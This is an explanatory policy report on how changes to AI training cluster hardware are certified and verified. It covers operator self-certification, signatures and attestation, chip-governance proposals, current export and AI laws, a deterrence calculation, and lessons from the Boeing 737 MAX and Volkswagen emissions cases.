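# Self-certification of hardware changes in AI training clusters

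## What counts as a hardware change, and who certifies it

An AI training cluster is a large group of computers, wired closely together, on which a company or state body trains AI models. The largest contain more than 100,000 specialised chips. Clusters change constantly as parts fail, newer chips replace older ones, and technicians move cables and load new firmware, the low-level code that runs on each device. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites Meta's training run for Llama 3, which was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days.

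Some laws and treaty proposals impose duties that depend on a cluster's size, the location of its chips or the work they do. Anyone enforcing such a rule needs to know what the cluster contains. The baseline inventory, an agreed list of devices and connections, becomes outdated unless someone records each later change and vouches for the record. Under self-certification, the operator (the body that physically controls and runs the cluster) approves and signs a statement that the change is as described and permitted. The chip maker or an outside body could sign instead. Whoever signs is the certifier, and the outside party that needs to know whether the operator's claims are true is the verifier.

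No regime in force appears to certify individual hardware changes for AI governance, and proposals seldom mention the idea. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) categorizes the policies in eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations and five limit the speed of links between chips, but certifying a swap or a rewiring is not one of the categories. Because the paper merges related policies into broad categories, one of the registry proposals could still include such a procedure, which a registry would need to stay accurate.

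### The parts of a cluster

The glossary in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the hardware as a set of nested units. An accelerator is a circuit board that holds an AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, and its memory. A server is an enclosure that holds several accelerators and their supporting chips. Servers stand in racks, connected racks make up a cluster, and a data centre houses the cluster. The supporting chips include general-purpose host processors, which manage the accelerators, and network cards, which exchange data with other servers through switches.

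Fast links allow thousands of chips to work as one training machine. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives rough figures for the H100: 3,000 gigabytes per second between the chip and its memory, 900 over NVLink (Nvidia's direct link between chips), and 128 over PCIe, the connection that leads towards the wider network. In a common method of training, groups of chips work on different portions of the data and then average their gradients, the corrections each group has computed for the model. Ordinary training repeats this exchange at every step. For a model of 405 billion parameters, at two bytes each, one full set of gradients is 810 gigabytes. A single link at NVLink speed carries that in under a second, while a link of one gigabyte per second needs more than 13 minutes.

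A baseline inventory has to cover cables as well as equipment. A list of equipment alone does not determine how large a cluster is, because the same servers can form different networks. The chip maker AMD has published a reference design for clusters of 1,024 to 8,192 GPUs (the most common type of AI chip). In one of its layouts, all of a server's network cards connect to the same switch, while in a "rail" layout they connect to different switches.

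No single device has information about the whole cluster, either. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a host processor can detect the connections of its own server but may lack information on the rest, and that network cards and switches receive information only about the devices next to them. Management software can assemble the full picture, but the operator runs that software.

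### Changes that matter and changes that do not

US Executive Order 14110, in force from October 2023 until its revocation in January 2025, set a reporting threshold for clusters at 10^20 operations per second, roughly 100,000 H100s, combined with fast networking. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the networking threshold as 100 gigabits per second. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), which discusses the order together with the Commerce Department's proposed rule for implementing it, gives 300. At that scale, a single chip hardly matters unless the cluster is already close to the threshold. A draft treaty that Scher and colleagues published in 2025 sets a far lower threshold of 16 H100s' computing power, or 15,840 trillion operations per second, so one repair can push a cluster over it. For example, a cluster of 50 A100s, an older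 Nvidia chip that performs about 312 trillion operations per second, totals 15,600 trillion, just under the threshold. If one A100 fails and the operator replaces it with an H100, the total rises to 16,278 trillion and the cluster would need to be registered, although the operator may log the repair only as "failed accelerator replaced".

| Change | Rule on training size | Rule on location | Rule on use |
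|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a chip, or replacing one with a faster model | Matters | Matters for the chip that arrives | Sometimes matters |
| Removing a chip | Lowers the total | Matters: the chip is now elsewhere | Rarely matters |
| Replacing a chip with an identical one | Trivial if the old chip is truly out of service | Matters for the old chip | Trivial |
| New links between groups of chips | Matters if the rule counts linked chips | Trivial | Matters if the rule permits running models but not training them |
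| Replacing a host processor | Usually trivial | Usually trivial | Matters if it takes part in checks on the chips |
| Updating firmware | Matters if firmware enforces a limit | Matters if firmware answers location checks | Matters if firmware measures the work |
| Replacing a fan, or a cable between the same two ports | Trivial | Trivial | Trivial |

A record needs to include a chip's memory as well as its speed. The same 50 A100s, in their 80-gigabyte version, have 4,000 gigabytes of memory in total, more than three times as much as 16 H100s, so they can hold much larger models. For this reason, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* recommends a second threshold, set at 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Under such a rule, replacing a chip with one of equal speed but more memory would also matter.

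Removing chips may be the most important hardware change for export controls, even though it raises no concern about cluster size. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the US think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes a reported smuggling case involving 2,400 AI chips. The smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought the chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Because the chips were removed after the inspection, an inventory made that day would have been correct.

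Rewiring a cluster can be as serious as adding or removing chips. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that the operator has declared to be separate. Firmware updates are even harder to spot, because every serial number stays where it was. They are also the only kind of hardware change that an outside party already certifies routinely. Petrie and Aarne explain that devices with Secure Boot are supposed to run only firmware signed by the manufacturer. However, manufacturers sign firmware for their own security and commercial reasons, and their signature doesn't certify that an update complies with a rule on AI training.

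Routine upkeep, such as cleaning optical connectors or reseating a transceiver (the part that links a device to a network cable), does not count as a hardware change because it alters neither what the cluster contains nor what it can do. Other work is harder to classify. Replacing a cable is trivial if both ends stay on the same ports, but may be serious if one end moves to another group of chips. A scheme that sorts changes by the technician's work order lets the operator decide which ones are trivial. It is safer to compare the connections before and after the work.

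### What a signature on a record proves

A digital signature depends on two mathematically linked keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. To sign a record m, the signer's computer computes a short fingerprint of it, the hash H(m), and then a signature s = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone can then run Verify(public key, H(m), s). For practical purposes, this check succeeds only if the holder of the private key signed exactly that record, so changing even one character of m makes it fail.

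The reader still has to know whose public key it is. They can learn this from a certificate, which in this case is a digitally signed statement that ties a public key to a named organisation or device. It is signed by a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature others have agreed to accept. Web browsers use the same arrangement to recognise a bank's website.

Suppose a technician takes chip A out of slot 4 of server 17 and puts in chip B. The operator writes a record with both serial numbers, the slot, the time and the reason ("A failed"), signs it and sends it to the verifier. The verifier checks the operator's signature on the record, the CA's signature on the operator's certificate, and whether the CA has withdrawn that certificate. If all three checks pass, the verifier knows that the record came from someone with the operator's key and that nobody has altered it since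 it was signed. If an inspector later finds chip A in use in another building, the operator will struggle to deny having signed the record.

A valid signature does not prove that the record is true. The signature is just as valid if A never failed, if B is in a different hall, or if 30 more chips arrived the same night and nobody recorded them. Further signatures can each add a specific fact. If B has a hardware-rooted key, a secret key meant never to leave the chip, it can sign a fresh random number from the verifier. This shows that B exists and is switched on, but not which slot it occupies. (A device's signed report on its identity and software is called attestation.) An outside technician can also sign as a witness. Chip A is harder to verify because a dead chip cannot sign anything, and a distant verifier cannot distinguish it from a working chip that somebody has unplugged and taken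 away.

### The conflict of interest

The operator knows the most about a hardware change but can also gain from recording it falsely. This makes self-certification a problem even when the operator is honest, because a verifier who has only the record cannot tell whether it is true.

An operator's incentive to misreport its hardware depends on the rule. A limit on training size gives it a reason to leave chips out of the record, while an export control gives it a reason to keep chips on the record after they have gone. Honest operators need a way to prove that they are doing neither. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) gives two hypothetical examples. One operator wants to prove that its chips form only small clusters, so that it might avoid closer checks, and another wants to prove that all the chips it bought for a site are still networked together there. Neither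 operator's word is enough to prove its claim. Aarne argues in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that data centres should treat the ability to make checkable claims about their own configuration as a security goal, and describes the existing technology for this as a patchwork that lacks common standards.

Commercial customers face a milder version of this problem. Alpay and Alpay (2026) observe in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* that a company renting AI chips in the cloud must trust the provider that the chip remains the same physical machine, belongs to the class on the bill and runs at the advertised site. Technical work on AI verification starts from the same division between the party that runs the hardware and the party that has to trust it. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026),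 the operator is the "Prover", who must demonstrate to a "Verifier" that the cluster ran no undeclared work.

Having someone other than the operator certify hardware changes does not remove the difficulty. The chip maker can recognise its own products but does not normally see which slots they occupy or where the cables run. An outside body knows only what the operator shows it and what its own inspectors find. Either may have less reason to lie than the operator, but if it signs whatever the operator reports, the operator is in effect still certifying its own changes.

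### Two proposals under which a change would need approval

In 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, proposed the "fixed set", in which chips leave assembly as a pod, a group whose members can exchange data quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. According to O'Gara and colleagues, the chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as altered firmware or an extra chip in the pod, and stop working if they found one. Ansari reports a proposed limit of less than one gigabyte per second for the outside link, compared with 900 over NVLink. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, sketch a related limit with pods of, for example, 128 chips. The outside links could carry a finished model's text output but not training gradients, and the scheme would rely on physical access and monitoring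 rather than new chips.

O'Gara and colleagues also describe a looser scheme, the "adjustable cap". Each chip carries a cryptographic identity, and chips check one another's identities before they exchange data. Each chip may communicate with a limited number of others, and only a trusted entity, such as a regulator, can authorise a change to this limit. If the limit is lowered, the chips reduce their connections. CNAS describes a similar limit but gives the chips' exporter the power to change it.

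Under a fixed set, replacing chip A with chip B always needs approval, however routine the swap, because B is not already part of the pod. Under an adjustable cap, the number of chips stays the same, so the scheme as published would require no new authorisation as long as B has a valid identity and the other chips stop counting A. Only growth in the number of chips would go to the regulator. This means far less paperwork, but also that nobody outside has to ask what happened to A.

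Neither scheme exists in working form. Ansari rates limits built into the chips as speculative and limits imposed by outside equipment as near-term. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) likewise reports that such enforcement mechanisms remain largely policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build. Training methods that need little communication could also undermine the premise of both schemes. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* calculates that scattered sites, each with no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, could complete a training run of more than 10^25 operations over connections of under 40 megabits per second. If that is right, it will become less important over time to know which chips share a pod and more important to know how many chips an operator has in total.

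O'Gara and colleagues noted in May 2025 that any solution must allow operators to replace failed units, and that this may be especially hard for the fixed set. They left open whether there is a secure way to update the list of permitted chips for such repairs. The risk is that an operator can use the same update process to add chips and expand the cluster.

Petrie and Aarne partly answer this with flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a proposed sealed unit that surrounds an AI chip and contains a small processor to check agreed rules. Before a cluster starts work, the operator declares the identity numbers of the devices that will communicate. In one version of the protocol, each small processor then requests permission from an outside governance system and receives an approval certificate and the public keys of the listed devices. The processors use those keys to encrypt traffic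 so that unlisted devices cannot read it. In the other version, the processors look up the keys in a local table, typically from the manufacturer, without outside approval.

With outside approval, a replacement could be made through a new declaration that lists B in place of A. But the protocol has no step that retires A or requires evidence that A failed. More recent work does not appear to have filled this gap. In April 2026, Ansari still described the fixed set's restriction as something that does not yet exist. For now, designers of such a scheme must choose between letting pods shrink as their chips fail and adding an approval channel whose holder could also enlarge the pods.

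## Where operators' own statements are accepted today

Several laws already rely on what companies state about their computing power or hardware, though no law in force appears to require approval for individual repairs. In the European Union, the statement comes from the company that trained a model, while under US export controls it comes mostly from the chip seller. The operator often supplies the underlying facts without signing anything that reaches the government.

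| Instrument | Who makes the statement | Who checks it | Must anyone report a later hardware change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for models trained with more than 10^25 operations | The model's developer | The European Commission | No |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | Whoever held a very large cluster | The Commerce Department | New clusters, but not individual repairs |
| US rule on H200-class exports to China (January 2026) | The exporter | An independent laboratory, for the chips' specifications; the Commerce Department, for the rest | No, unless the chips pass to someone else |
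| US rule on remote access (November 2026) | The exporter, using the data centre's customer records | The Commerce Department | Only if the change brings the site under the rule |
| Chip Security Act, text of June 2026 (not yet law) | An auditor, a company or the chip itself | The Commerce Department | Possibly, if nobody can account for a chip |

### Figures for training compute

Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, and its developer takes on extra duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold or learning that the model will meet it. The developer calculates the figure itself, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 allow it to do so by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed achieved. For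 example, 10,000 chips that each average 400 trillion operations per second reach the threshold after about 29 days. If the developer left 2,000 of those chips out of the count, its estimate for the same run would be 8 × 10^24 operations, and the model would seem to need no notification.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying incorrect information can itself lead to a fine, which makes a false figure riskier. But the powers mostly cover documents and models rather than data centres, and the Act doesn't require developers to keep an inventory of the cluster or report changes to it. A developer that rents its chips may have to rely on the cloud company's figures.

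Executive Order 14110 came closer to the hardware. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a cluster above the threshold, including its location and total computing power. An expansion would therefore have changed the reported total, while a like-for-like repair would not. The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. (Ansari names Executive Order 14179, which followed three days later and ordered a review of actions taken under the old order.)

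In April 2026, Ansari concluded that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. This is still true of the EU, where the Commission can now question a developer's figure but has no technical means of measuring it. The US order that Ansari describes had ended more than a year earlier. The conclusion fits the UK only loosely, because the country's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, and no compute threshold triggers the tests. The conclusion also covers only training compute. US export rules, which apply to the chips themselves, include some outside checks.

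Self-reporting may be a reasonable place to begin. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, warns that it does not replace external oversight. However, the board expects sophisticated checks built into chips to take a few years to develop and install widely, and suggests starting with self-reporting, cryptographic audit trails or both. It also describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company supplying the computing power verifies the notification before granting access. This adds a second party only when the developer rents its cluster, because a company that trains on its own hardware would be checking its own notification.

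### Tests before export

Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, presumed that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS considers applications case by case if the exporter certifies several conditions, including that the sale will not delay US orders and that the chips are not for military use. The exporter must also supply evidence that the computing power shipped to China will be no more than half of what US customers have received in the same product, and the policy requires an outside test of the hardware.

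BIS receives some of the required information second-hand, because the buyer describes its customer checks to the exporter, who passes the description on with an account of the buyer's physical security. BIS commits to routinely confirming relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considers appropriate, but the rule does not require it to visit the buyer's site.

Only the chips' specifications need independent testing. Before each shipment leaves the US, a laboratory with no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee must confirm that the chips' processing performance, memory bandwidth, link bandwidth and memory capacity do not exceed the figures in the application. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so the exporter cannot hand over only chips that it knows will pass. The exporter then sends the laboratory's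 certificate to BIS.

The test establishes what type of chip is in the shipment but not where the chip will be six months later, and the rule doesn't require anyone to report that a chip has failed or been replaced. Transferring a chip to another party in China would need a further licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse, but this restriction works only if someone applies or BIS discovers the transfer. In *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, Tang and Tran (2026) consider the licence conditions difficult to audit and enforce once the chips are in China, where buyers can redirect them. The rule may matter less in practice for now, since Nvidia told investors in late 2026 that it had stopped selling H200s under these licences, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

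### Changes after delivery

A newer BIS rule covers some changes after the chips arrive. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives its effective date as 19 November 2026. The rule targets companies that use advanced chips remotely instead of importing them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s.

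The proof here consists largely of the data centre's own records. To show that it had no knowledge of a prohibited use, the exporter must obtain and keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their ownership. If the data centre will not provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before proceeding.

The duty can also arise after installation. A foreign data centre that later begins providing the restricted access needs authorisation even for chips it already has. Rewiring could have the same effect as this change of use, because the limit applies to linked data centres together. Suppose one site supplies a Chinese company with 7 million TPP and a separate site supplies it with 6 million. If the operator links the sites so that they share work, without moving any chips, the total would appear to exceed the limit.

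For five countries with a higher risk of smuggling, including Malaysia and Singapore, the rule requires licences for advanced chips but exempts recipients headquartered in the US, subject to reporting. Law firms differ on who must report. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns monthly reports to the recipients, so operators would regularly vouch for themselves. Morrison Foerster instead assigns reporting to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips, which would require suppliers to vouch for equipment they may no longer see.

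Malaysia may introduce a more direct reporting duty. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. This would give the government a record of chips arriving, but not necessarily of chips leaving.

### The Chip Security Act and repairs

The Chip Security Act comes closest to addressing hardware changes, but it was not yet law in early December 2026. FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025) shows that it was introduced in the House in May 2025 and that a committee voted 42–0 in March 2026 to advance it. By November the Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that congressional leaders have since agreed to put it in the final defence package,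 which Congress still has to pass.

*US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) describes the bill as requiring chipmakers to track their advanced chips and report suspected diversion. The June 2026 text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), leaves more room for other methods. It would have the Commerce Department require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be a regular audit or inventory at the buyer's site, a location check in which the chip responds to a trusted server, or a company's periodic statement that all its chips are accounted for.

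The company's statement is a form of self-certification, with conditions. The company must be headquartered in the US, belong to a company that is, or be one that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable. The Secretary must also determine that the US-headquartered company verifiably certifies its continuous and secure control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal. An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee mentioned only control and operation. The addition matters because chips can legitimately leave the inventory for repair or disposal. If chip A fails and the operator replaces it with chip B, a statement under the June text would have to cover both what happened to A and the arrival of B.

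The bill's wording covers only repairs that the company carries out or directly supervises, so the company's certification may not cover work done at an outside workshop. The bill also does not require a report on each repair. The Commerce Department could require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited country, after giving them reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. The department could also keep its own record of each exported chip's location and current user.

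The bill would not help verify a complete baseline inventory, because it excludes all chips inside the US, as well as general-purpose processors and network switch chips. An operator abroad could rewire its cluster and still truthfully state that every AI chip is accounted for.

The government would also have limited capacity to check these statements. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the House bill to add work for about 10 full-time BIS employees, at a cost of $12 million over 2026–2031. Its estimate covers writing regulations, processing licences, identifying unlicensed exporters and preparing reports, but does not list visits to data centres.

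According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, location signals are the hardest of the three methods to evade. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, also found them the cheapest. Because the signals are hard to evade, an operator with something to hide would have reason to prefer a written statement. But Tang and Tran report that early prototypes can locate a chip only to within a few hundred miles, so they would not detect a move to another building in the same city.

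Nvidia has begun to require some checks by contract. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company announced on 30 November 2026 that "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that rent out AI chips) outside the US must use its Fleet Intelligence software. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* explains that this will let Nvidia verify the chips' identities and locations during BIS inspections. Nvidia also plans to visit sites after delivery. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for customers who don't comply.

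### Audits of AI developers

In September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary White House accord. The Associated Press reported that its commitments cover internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of them specifically concerns what a cluster contains, and the accord is not legally enforceable.

Illinois SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 concerns a register of AI auditors. Neither measure appears to require an auditor to compare the machines in a data centre with the operator's records. An auditor could therefore approve a developer's safety procedures without discovering that its hardware inventory is wrong.

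## Deciding when the operator's word is enough

Most current rules accept a company's own statement because nobody else has the information. Whether such a statement is enough for a hardware change depends on the kind of change and how far the operator would go to hide it.

### The case for self-certification

The operator's technicians remove the failed part, read the error logs and know what they installed in its place. A second signature based on their account can add delay without adding information.

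Approval delays matter because hardware changes are frequent. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have nearly 50 interruptions a day at the rate of Meta's Llama 3 run, which used about 16,000. Not every interruption requires a new part, but if each did and a reviewer spent 15 minutes on it, a single cluster would need about 12 hours of review a day. Spare servers make delays matter somewhat less, since training can often continue on them while a repair waits for approval.

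Self-certification also protects sensitive details, because the operator can send out short signed summaries and keep the detailed logs on site for an auditor. A full record of chips and cables could show a competitor how the operator builds its training systems and help an attacker choose a target. O'Gara and colleagues add that a regulator with too much information about chips, and too much power to restrict them, could itself become a danger.

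Finally, signing a false certification can be a crime. In the United States, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency faces up to five years in prison. An engineer who signs by name therefore has a personal reason to get the record right. Outside approval can weaken that incentive, because the operator can later point out that the regulator approved the change.

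### The case against it

Liability for false statements covers only the statements that the operator makes. An operator that installs 30 chips and records none of them has issued no false certificate to prosecute. A self-certification scheme therefore needs a regular signed statement from the operator that its list of changes is complete, so that omitting a change makes that statement false.

The person who signs the certification usually works for the company that wants the cluster running. This can affect what they certify even if no manager orders them to lie. An engineer under pressure to finish a repair may describe a doubtful change as routine, and colleagues who depend on the same schedule have little reason to object.

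Punishment may also come too late. If an inspector discovers a year later that a cluster was over its limit, the operator has already trained the model, and a fine does not remove what the model can do.

### Three adversarial settings

These objections apply more strongly to some operators than to others. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne et al., 2024) distinguishes three settings by how hard someone would try to defeat a check. Its "adversary" can be a company trying to evade a regulation as well as a hostile state.

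In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very averse to discovery. An established cloud company with government contracts might fit this description. Its signature deserves considerable weight, because lying would risk a valuable business for a small advantage. Mistakes are likely to be a bigger problem than lies, and occasional audits can find them.

Covertly adversarial attackers will commit substantial resources but still want to avoid being caught, as did the smuggler who fooled inspectors in Malaysia. Such an operator will sign a false record if it expects nobody to contradict it. The signature is useful mainly because it ties the operator to a specific claim that someone can test. CNAS suggests chips that show lasting signs of tampering could provide enough security where occasional physical inspections are possible.

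In an openly adversarial setting, attackers will spend very large sums and do not care if they are caught, so the operator's signature is almost worthless as evidence. It may still help other governments show that a state broke its promise, but that will not stop the state from using its chips.

The three settings describe willingness to cheat, while Ansari sorts attackers by capability into commercial firms, well-resourced non-state groups and states. A regulator needs to consider both. A state with a laboratory that can alter circuits may still hide its cheating because it wants its rivals to stay in a treaty. A small company close to bankruptcy may stop caring whether it is caught but be unable to fake a chip's identity. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, expect that agreements between states will need active oversight to detect and deter cheating,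 since existing tamper protection may not be enough.

An operator's situation can also change. A company that reports honestly when it is far below a limit may stop doing so when a competitor is ahead and its next cluster would exceed the limit.

### When cheating does not pay

A simple calculation shows how much detection a scheme needs when the operator does care about being caught. Let G be the operator's gain from a false certificate that nobody detects, L its loss if someone does, and p the probability of detection. The operator expects to gain G with probability 1 − p and to lose L with probability p, so the expected value of cheating is:

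(1 − p) × G − p × L

Cheating does not pay when this is zero or less, which means that G must be no more than p × (G + L). Dividing both sides by G + L gives the deterrence condition:

p ≥ G / (G + L)

Suppose a false certificate would let an operator finish a training run worth $500 million to it. If the operator would lose $2 billion by being caught, the verifier needs at least a 20% chance of detecting the false certificate to deter the operator. If the operator would lose only $100 million, the verifier needs an 83% chance.

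This version assumes that an operator who is caught loses the gain and also pays the penalty. That may hold for a chip the authorities can seize, but a company might keep a model it has already trained. If so, it gains G whether or not it is caught, and the condition becomes p ≥ G / L. The table uses the same $500 million gain. Its middle row shows the fine for a company with $20 billion in sales at 3% of turnover, the percentage in the EU AI Act.

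| Loss if caught | Detection needed if the operator forfeits the gain | Detection needed if it keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 20% | 25% |
| $600 million | 45% | 83% |
| $100 million | 83% | No probability is high enough |

The bottom row matters most for rules on training. If the penalty is smaller than a gain the operator can keep, better inspections cannot make cheating unprofitable. The regulator then needs a larger penalty, a way to take the gain away, or the power to stop the change in advance.

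The probability p also has to account for every step between the false certificate and the penalty. If inspectors find 20% of false certificates but can prove only half of those cases, the operator faces a 10% chance of punishment. To raise that to 20%, the inspectors would have to find 40%. Deterrence depends on the operator's own estimate of p, so a detection method that operators don't know about may catch cheats without discouraging any.

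The calculation doesn't account for honest mistakes. A cluster with nearly 50 repairs a day would produce more than 17,000 records a year. If technicians got 0.5% of them wrong, an auditor would find about 85 false certificates that involved no plan to cheat. Heavy fines would mostly punish carelessness and might encourage staff to hide mistakes, while small fines would do little to deter deliberate lies. A scheme can reduce this problem by letting operators correct errors without penalty before an audit begins.

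A company's staff also weigh different gains and losses than the company does. A technician who steals a chip weighs its $30,000 value against losing a job, while the $2 billion loss falls on shareholders. A manager may expect to receive a bonus this year and to have changed employers by the time anyone checks. Penalizing individuals and requiring two people to sign both help.

Some operators also have little to lose. A shell company can pay no more than it owns. A state that does not fear sanctions has an L close to zero, so the required probability of detection approaches 100%. Even for a company that responds to penalties, the condition compares only its own gain and loss, so if a false certificate could cause much greater harm to other people, a regulator should want a detection rate well above the minimum.

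### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it delegates much of the work to manufacturers. Some Boeing employees serve as "authorised representatives", who judge on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its requirements. Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 Boeing's engineers were responsible for 87% of the 737 MAX's certification. This included the plans covering MCAS, new software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a pilot's command. According to Insurance Journal (2020), the FAA at first reserved the right to review MCAS itself but handed the final approval back to Boeing late in the process.

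The harshest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff. It found that Boeing concealed the existence of MCAS from pilots. Boeing also learned that a warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the aircraft, but kept delivering them without telling the FAA. In a simulator, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, which he considered catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume a response within four seconds. Boeing did not share the result, and no rule required it to.

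The authorised representatives did not close this gap. In 2013 one of them agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, which would avoid stricter FAA requirements. In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation of MCAS and faulty sensor data, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Repeated activation and faulty sensor data both contributed to crashes in October 2018 and March 2019 that killed 346 people.

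No inspection found the problem before the crashes exposed it. In February 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, found that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident. It also found that Boeing's delegated staff were not independent enough. Yet it concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process.

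A cluster scheme could easily repeat a weakness in this process. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports from the inspector general's findings that the FAA relied on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not flag MCAS. An operator that could classify the rewiring of two clusters as maintenance could avoid review in the same way. The simulator result points to another weakness, which is why rules should list the evidence an operator must hand over, including unfavorable test results.

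Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and gives the FAA more control over who serves as a representative. The act also set up an expert panel, which made 53 recommendations, 44 of them for Boeing alone. The FAA accepted them in full, according to its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024). But reform has been slow. In October 2024 the Department of Transportation OIG's *FAA’s Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) judged those processes ineffective.

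More work by the FAA might not have solved every problem. The House committee cites several cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's technical experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft internal survey, 43% of the FAA safety staff who responded thought the agency delegated too much, but 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Carmakers in the United States run official emissions tests on their own cars and submit the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The agency retests some models and issues a certificate for each one that meets the standard. Volkswagen used this system to sell diesel cars that performed well only under test conditions.

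The EPA described the method in its notice of violation of 18 September 2015. Software in the cars detected an official test from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure, and turned the emissions controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's test figures were real measurements, but they did not reflect the cars' emissions on the road.

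Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy while working for a non-profit group, the International Council on Clean Transportation. They fitted portable equipment to diesel cars, drove them on ordinary roads and published the results in 2014. When regulators asked about the cars they had already approved, Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year and carried out a recall that did little to reduce emissions. According to the EPA's notice, the company admitted to the software only after the EPA and California's regulator said they would not approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation.

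The EPA then told carmakers that it would add tests under conditions they could not predict. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017. Since 2020 the European Commission has also been able to test cars itself and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.

In January 2017 the US Justice Department announced that Volkswagen would plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. If the company had gained $500 million, a penalty that large should have deterred it even if the chance of detection was only just over 10%. The people responsible must have thought the chance was lower, expected a smaller penalty, or never made the calculation. Fiat Chrysler and Daimler later settled similar US claims about the software in their diesel cars.

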